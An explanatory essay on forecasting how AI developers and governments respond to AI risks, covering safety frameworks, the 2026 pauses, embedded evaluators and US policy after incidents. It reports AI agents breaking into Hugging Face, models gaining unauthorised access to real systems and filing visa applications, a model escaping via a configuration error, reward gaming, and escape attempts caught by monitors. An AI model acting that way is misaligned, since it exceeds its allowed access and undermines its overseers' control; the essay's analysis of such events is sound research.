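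It is therefore still uncertain whether OpenAI can pay for its plans to 2030, and the outcome depends largely on investors. They are more likely to provide money if they expect others to do so, as in the earlier example of the bank run, where forecasts of failure and survival could both prove correct. A forecaster who divides OpenAI's cash by its monthly losses assumes that neither the company nor its investors will respond. It would also be a mistake to assume that investors will provide the money because they always have before, since the $207 billion in HSBC's estimate is about five times the round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in March 2025.

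## What AI developers promised to do under pressure and what they did

Whether investors will keep funding OpenAI's plans depends on responses that nobody has written down. Forecasters have more evidence when the pressure comes from a dangerous model, because the frontier developers have published how they intend to respond. Their safety frameworks set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, pauses or limits on release. Each rule is a written reaction function of the form "if a model reaches capability X, the developer does Y". Forecasters can compare these rules with what the developers did in 2026.

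### Three written reaction functions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal.

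Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies less on fixed triggers and more on published risk assessments.

| Framework | Trigger | Response | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
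| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | Stronger security, and a review of the safeguards before release | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Mainly Anthropic's own assessment of the risk | Regular risk reports, published safety goals and outside review | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead |

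The key words in OpenAI's clause are "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the revision, OpenAI had promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

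A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may protect nobody if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model. But the company has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it stands to make money if it finds them poor. A forecaster predicting one developer's conduct therefore also has to predict what its rivals will release and how the developer will judge those releases.

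### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not meet them. The policy influenced what Anthropic did in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with biological weapons. This took some effort but did not require a pause.

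Anthropic's pledge to pause was always conditional. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

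In announcing the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argued that a developer that stops on principle may not make the world safer if its rivals carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it broke its promises.

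How much version 3.0 lowers the chance of a pause depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old pledge. Suppose there is a 20% chance in a given year that Anthropic's models outrun its safeguards, and an 80% chance that it would then have kept the pledge. The chance of a pause was 20% × 80% = 16%. If a pause now also requires a significant lead, and the chance of having one is 25%, the chance of a pause falls to 4%. Someone who thought Anthropic had only a 25% chance of keeping the pledge would have started at 5%, so version 3.0 could lower their estimate by at most five percentage points.

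The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them dated between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the revisions may be minor, but anyone who uses such a framework to forecast a developer's conduct two years ahead has to include the chance that the developer will have rewritten the relevant rule by then.

### The pauses of August 2026

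A developer might slow down because of its framework, an incident, public pressure or its rivals, and each of these should affect its behaviour differently. If it is following its framework, it should act when a test result crosses a threshold, and mainly on the model concerned. If it is responding to an incident, it should act soon after discovering what happened and fix whatever failed. Public pressure should have its main effect after disclosure. Competition should usually make pauses rarer and shorter, unless customers or employees reward caution.

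In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run.

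OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for pausing. The attack better explains the two-week pause, which covered more than Astra even though Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI also used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. The start date would be better evidence, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August and a pause that began earlier could not have been a response to it. *Path to Astra* places the pause after the attack but doesn't give its start date. Both reasons could explain the longer hold on the largest run, which lasted until 28 August.

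Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. A company under criticism would prefer that account whether or not it was true. Public pressure may well have contributed, since the attack was known from mid-July, but the timing does not distinguish the effect of that pressure from the effect of the attack itself.

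OpenAI paused despite competition from Anthropic. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also accepted a continuing increase in computation for its new monitoring, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20%.

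Anthropic had also paused some work. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, and an automatic monitor could block a model's escape attempt, end the task and alert a person.

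The incidents best explain these measures, because each measure fixed a weakness the incidents had exposed. The framework explains little, because version 3.0 had dropped the pledge to pause and Anthropic had judged a general pause unnecessary. Anthropic's rival OpenAI played a part, though not through competition. Its disclosure of its own accident had prompted the search in which Anthropic found the three incidents. The dates of the two announcements don't show that Anthropic copied OpenAI's pause, because Anthropic's pause began after the July incidents and the two pauses may have overlapped.

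Anthropic also describes costly measures it took before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its reward. In April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If the account is accurate, the company sometimes acts on its own findings without a public scandal. But it published the account after the incidents, when it had reason to show that it had been careful. The effort had also largely overlooked evaluations run by outside companies, where the three incidents occurred.

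### Astra, a second pause and a withheld model

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, but limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The framework explains well why the release took this form, since OpenAI had to show that it had protections suited to a Critical model.

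The framework did not specify how strong the protections had to be. In tests with requests designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve got past the model itself, although OpenAI had other filters behind it. OpenAI decided when the model had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough, and it published both decisions 25 days after first raising the possibility. A company that only wanted to sell the model might have kept to the same timetable. But OpenAI did not invoke the clause on competitors in *Path to Astra*, so there is no sign that it formally lowered its requirements because of a rival.

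The next pause followed an incident much more directly and involved no new capability threshold. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model had detected the breach and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

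The breach explains why OpenAI acted in September, but the company could have stopped only the affected run. It may have stopped more because it feared that other runs had the same flaw. It may also have been responding to public pressure, since it had just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and some news reports gave those episodes as the reason for the pause. The evidence does not show whether caution or public pressure led to the wider halt.

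On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. These standards were stricter than the published framework, since the 2025 capability levels concern what a model can do and the failed tests concerned whether it respected limits. Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large training run. The company was still working on a framework to codify them.

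A forecaster with the 2025 framework could have predicted a restricted release for a Critical model, but would have found little in it to suggest that OpenAI would withhold that model's successor because it was disobedient. Withholding the successor is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny, because investigators, journalists and the company's own staff were all paying close attention at the time.

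### The letter, the essays and the replies

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, where managers choose safety over speed, and pacing across the industry, which needs verifiable coordination. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for industry-wide pacing. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside each company, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of development, and coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,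 supported the essay. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the theory behind unilateral steps a "Race to the Top". It predicts that one developer's caution makes its rivals more careful, which is the opposite of the prediction behind the competitor clauses. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment. When Anthropic recruits somebody who values one of its safety practices, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The promise to admit evaluators offers a better test, because outsiders can compare what the two companies delivered.

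Thirty-three days after the pledge, Anthropic gave access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describe the terms. OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them.

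| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff not on an approved list |
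| Publication | No prior approval, limited redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The other agreements at OpenAI are narrower in some respects. METR will examine one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce has about six weeks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI linked them to a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise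 of "employee-like" access. As of early December, the terms fell short of that promise, though they went well beyond what OpenAI had offered outsiders before.

Anthropic came closer, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the categories in the October announcement, so the work may have had separate terms. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind that estimate.

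On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic slowed down even though it probably lacks the kind of lead that its policy now treats as a condition for a pause.

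Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of principles he wanted Congress to adopt, so Anthropic probably meant them to influence lawmakers and rivals as well as to improve safety. The company committed to less on its own than Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. It now waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, while he asks for a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares, listed eleven days earlier, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

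Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they proposed shared standards that would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Rivals thus quickly issued statements in response to each of Amodei's essays, but Google may not have slowed at all. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four releases of Google's Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

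### Independent scores of voluntary commitments

The pauses and delays come from a few companies in an unusual year, but researchers have also scored larger groups on their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the White House from 2023 onward. They scored the companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

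A low score on security is hard to interpret, because a company may keep good defences secret. A high score can also mislead if the company publishes documents that it doesn't fully follow. OpenAI scored highest in a study published less than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, although the commitments did not specifically cover that kind of accident.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the written frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores are not just due to criteria that no developer has tried to meet.

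The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in December 2025, using public information and a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D in preparing for threats to humanity's survival. The institute's views may have influenced its choice of criteria, but the other two studies used different methods and also found large gaps.

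All three assessments predate the 2026 pauses, and they measured what companies disclosed or wrote down more than what those companies would do in a crisis. A vague framework lets a developer do less than the public expects, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also used that freedom to do more than their published rules required. A low score is therefore mainly a reason to forecast a wider range of responses, and only secondarily a reason to expect none.

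## How governments respond to AI risks and incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did more than their published rules required, but they could have done less, since few laws required them to keep their promises. Governments can limit that freedom. People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether governments will, and events up to December 2026 partly test both sides' views.

### The dispute over whether society will react

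Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the pessimistic case in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five out of eight groups of three real students did nothing. If each of the three had acted independently with a probability of 75%, somebody would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but the students held back because the others seemed calm.

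Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He compared advances in AI to smoke under a door, because experts can always dispute what they mean. He predicted that nothing short of artificial general intelligence itself would create common knowledge that it was time to act. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that handles a danger very badly today will not become competent at the next warning.

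Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, described a similar future in *The next decades might be wild* (2022), though he had little confidence in the details. In his scenario for the 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. No major law follows, and the public forgets the attack within a week. Governments in the scenario do pass some AI safety laws to please voters, but these achieve almost nothing.

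Schubert objects that people would react far more strongly to such harm than to an oil spill, because an accident with a technology that becomes more powerful every year would make them fear a growing series of accidents. People understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't have that effect.

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, turned this objection into a general argument. Many stories about AI risk, he wrote, depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and recent events contradicted it. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and Congress was discussing legislation, although AI had so far done little harm. Barnett gave three reasons to expect more of the same:

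- People think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives society time to study failures.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated environment or have a second model check its answers for lies. He still expected legislators to get important details wrong, and he advised people worried about AI to work on the quality of regulation, since some regulation would come anyway.

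Several readers replied that people worried about AI catastrophe had worked hard to bring about the policies he cited, and should continue. One reader suggested China as a test, because such worries had less influence there. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before fear of AI catastrophe was widespread. The same reader thought that parts of Biden's order showed the influence of people with that fear. So governments seem likely to regulate AI in some form without prompting, but rules aimed at catastrophe may depend more on organised effort.

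Barnett answered that predicting what would happen without these advocates had little value, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is correct for a forecaster who only wants to know the outcome. But an advocate deciding whether to move to other work needs a forecast of what happens if the effort stops, which Barnett's 60–90% does not provide. Another critic warned that the trend could reverse.

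### Rules from 2023 to 2026

A government's response can reach three stages. First, officials announce what they will do or what they want companies to do. The response becomes binding when the law requires companies to comply, and it is enforced when an authority checks whether they do and acts against those that don't. The main measures since 2023 have reached different stages.

| Measure | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
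|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No longer in force |
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never binding |
| California's SB 53 | The governor signed it in September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The governor signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
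| EU duties for general-purpose models | They began in August 2025 | Binding, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | A law known as the Omnibus postponed them | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months, told developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump took office. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, has a mandate to demand or enforce reports of AI incidents. In 2025 the government moved CAISI's focus towards standards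 and innovation.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and signed a much narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely, and Illinois passed SB 315.

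At the federal level, this sequence contradicts Barnett's expectation that rules would become stricter as AI became more capable. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but the main federal safety rule disappeared. Events in the states and in Europe fit his view better. His forecast about deception is still open, with eight years left. SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but it doesn't require tests for deception. A forecaster would also first have to decide whether a state law counts.

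Advocates' influence is also easier to see after the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. If demand for regulation were enough to sustain a rule, a change of president should have mattered less. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, so a forecaster could have included this risk. A forecaster who assumed a 50% chance of a Republican victory and an 80% chance that the new president would then keep the promise would have estimated about a 40% chance of the order ending in January 2025.

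### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, and OpenAI then found that its agents were probably responsible. The table shows the number of days from the end of the attack to each official response in the United States.

| Date | Days | Response | New legal duty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
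| By 11 September | 60 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | None |
| By 14 September | 63 | Trump rejects guardrails for AI | None |
| 25 September | 74 | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | None |
| 29 September | 78 | Trump and six company heads sign a voluntary accord | None |
| 4 October | 83 | Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force | None |
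| 9 October | 88 | The force calls incident reporting mandatory | Unclear |
| Mid-October | About 93 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | To hand over documents |
| February 2027 | About 203 | The force's recommendations are due | None yet |

The president took about two months to state a position on guardrails, and the first compulsory demand for documents came after about three. Other officials probably commented earlier, so the first official statement may have come sooner. On 4 December, after 144 days, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary and said Democrats hoped to pass new federal guardrails the following year. Officials also held hearings elsewhere, including one in Australia and one at the New York City Council.

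In mid-September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed an accord that relied on internal and external auditors to assess safety, which he described as self-policing. His position changed less than it might appear, because he moved from rejecting rules to supporting voluntary ones, which left developers with the same legal duties as before.

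The Senate had been considering much stronger measures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have removed existing rules as well as added new ones. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to legislate before the November elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the elections. That report came out early on the morning of the day Trump signed the accord, so the signing did not stall the talks, though senators may have known that the accord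 was coming.

Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which suggests that the attack did not prompt it. The investigation became public one day after the accord, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The attack probably did influence the subpoenas, which ask for documents on safety incidents as well as on privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

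Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also mentions that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI at about the same time. A headline in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes the suit as being about young users' safety and mental health. A forecaster who treated every official action after July as a reaction to the attack would therefore overestimate how strongly governments respond to such incidents.

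Governments also depend on developers to tell them about incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy, replied within a day that all AI companies were obliged to report and repair such incidents. A forecaster would put the government's response time at within a day if measuring from the disclosure, but at about five months if measuring from the first application.

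The 9 October announcement set no penalty for companies that fail to report. A week later, the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. This suggests that the obligation announced on 9 October was a demand not yet backed by a settled rule.

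California's SB 53 required developers to report critical incidents, but its definition covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Although the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, it may have qualified under the clause on deceiving the developer, which applies only when the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions will likewise determine which incidents developers must report.

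Hobbhahn's forecast about attention was wrong. The 2026 incidents killed nobody but led to inquiries, subpoenas and a White House meeting over several months. In a poll that CBS News cited in October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some of the 56% may have cared more about electricity and water than about rogue agents.

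Hobbhahn's scenario fits better on legislation so far, since Congress has passed no major law in response. Yudkowsky's literal claim also still holds. The public was worried in the autumn of 2026, but Trump and Zuckerberg disputed that a slowdown was needed, so there was still no common knowledge that it was time to act. But the events weaken the suggestion that people will do little without an alarm, because OpenAI, Anthropic, several states and the European Union all acted while the meaning of the evidence was disputed.

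### Attention after a shock

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. He called the ones that can change policy "focusing events". They are sudden and rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. These events draw attention to a problem and help groups that already want change. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade.

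The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and suggested greater harm to come, but it did little visible damage to ordinary people. The visa applications fit the definition less well, because Anthropic disclosed them long after most had occurred. Proposals for a law already existed before the attack. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, had introduced a bill on frontier models in June.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in 1993 why policy tends to stay the same for years and then change abruptly. Politicians can follow only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials and interested companies, which have little reason to change policy much. When an issue reaches the wider public, other committees, courts and agencies take it up. Each new participant attracts more attention, and the old arrangements can then collapse quickly.

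A long-run average is a poor forecast of major laws when shocks make them much more likely. Suppose the chance of a major law is 3% in an ordinary year and 30% in the year after a shock, and that there were two shocks in the past twenty years. The average annual chance is (18 × 3% + 2 × 30%) / 20 = 5.7%, which is nearly twice the chance in an ordinary year and less than a fifth of the chance in the year after a shock.

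The lack of a federal AI law by December 2026 is only weak evidence that none will come, because legislatures are slow even when they do respond. It took about 17 months from the *Exxon Valdez* spill to the oil pollution law, 22 months from the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers to the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, and eight months from the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron to new accounting rules. These cases show that five months is early, though they can't show how often a shock leads to a law, because all three did. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance in July that a law would eventually pass, and a 10% chance that such a law would pass within five months, then five months without one should lower the estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

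Oil spills also support Hobbhahn's critics more than his comparison suggests. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling within weeks and later split up the agency that had supervised it. BP paid billions of dollars in penalties. Congress never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety, but officials continued to act under their existing powers after news coverage faded.

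### What a regulator is able and willing to do

The FTC's existing powers help explain why it was the first federal agency to impose a duty after the summer's incidents. It can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and according to The News International it has used this power against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. Italy's data protection authority also used existing law against ChatGPT in 2023. An agency that relies on existing law can investigate only what that law covers. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it cannot decide whether a model is too dangerous to train.

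Governments also need staff to read reports before anyone can act on them. Mehta argues that finding a risk is different from acting on it, and proposes a central office that would pass reports to groups with plans agreed in advance. Developers would automatically face stricter controls when a test result crossed a set threshold. This would give the government a written reaction function, as safety frameworks do for developers. It would shorten the response delay, but Mehta presents the system as a voluntary pilot that could later become law. Mehta also notes that even an established regime can weaken. In 2023, American regulators tightened the process for designating financial institutions as systemically important, and in 2026 they proposed a partial reversal.

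Companies lobby over which rules they face as well as whether they face any. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. A developer may prefer one federal law to many state laws, especially if the federal law overrides them. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how strict a rule it would accept. AP likewise found it unclear how much oversight the companies wanted.

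Governments also worry that strict rules will drive companies away or help a rival country. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, although his main objection was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how they were used. The European Commission cited missing technical standards when it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it was also trying to make European companies more competitive, and either reason could explain the delay. Trump has repeatedly described AI as vital to competition with China.

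Governments can still respond to AI risks in some ways while their countries compete. The US–China channel suggests that rivals may cooperate when both fear an accident and neither has to slow down. Within the United States, California's law gave New York a model to follow. Rivalry can also speed up regulation if a rule hurts the rival. A security scandal at Nvidia involving suspected Chinese intelligence broke at the end of October 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the scandal quickly led members of both parties to seek tighter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. These members could use a bill that Congress passes every year and argue from national security. Supporters of safety rules for American developers had neither advantage to the same extent.

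The elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. These majorities let them open inquiries, call witnesses and issue subpoenas. Before the new Congress met, Democratic committee leaders asked five developers to report incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special AI panel because it would take subjects away from them.

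These numbers support a confident forecast of more investigations in 2027 and a much less confident one of a binding federal safety law. According to the National Law Review, bipartisan proposals, such as those on children's online safety and chip exports, have the best chance of passing. Trump may change his position after another incident, as he partly did in September, or supporters of safety rules may attach them to a bill he wants to sign.

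### Right about the announcement, wrong about enforcement

Suppose a forecaster thinks a serious AI incident has a 95% chance of leading to an official announcement. If there is an announcement, there is a 40% chance of a binding rule within two years, and if there is a rule, a 50% chance that an authority enforces it within the same two years. The chance of an enforced rule is then 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.19. A 90% forecast that "the government will respond" is about right if it means an announcement, but far too high if it means enforcement.

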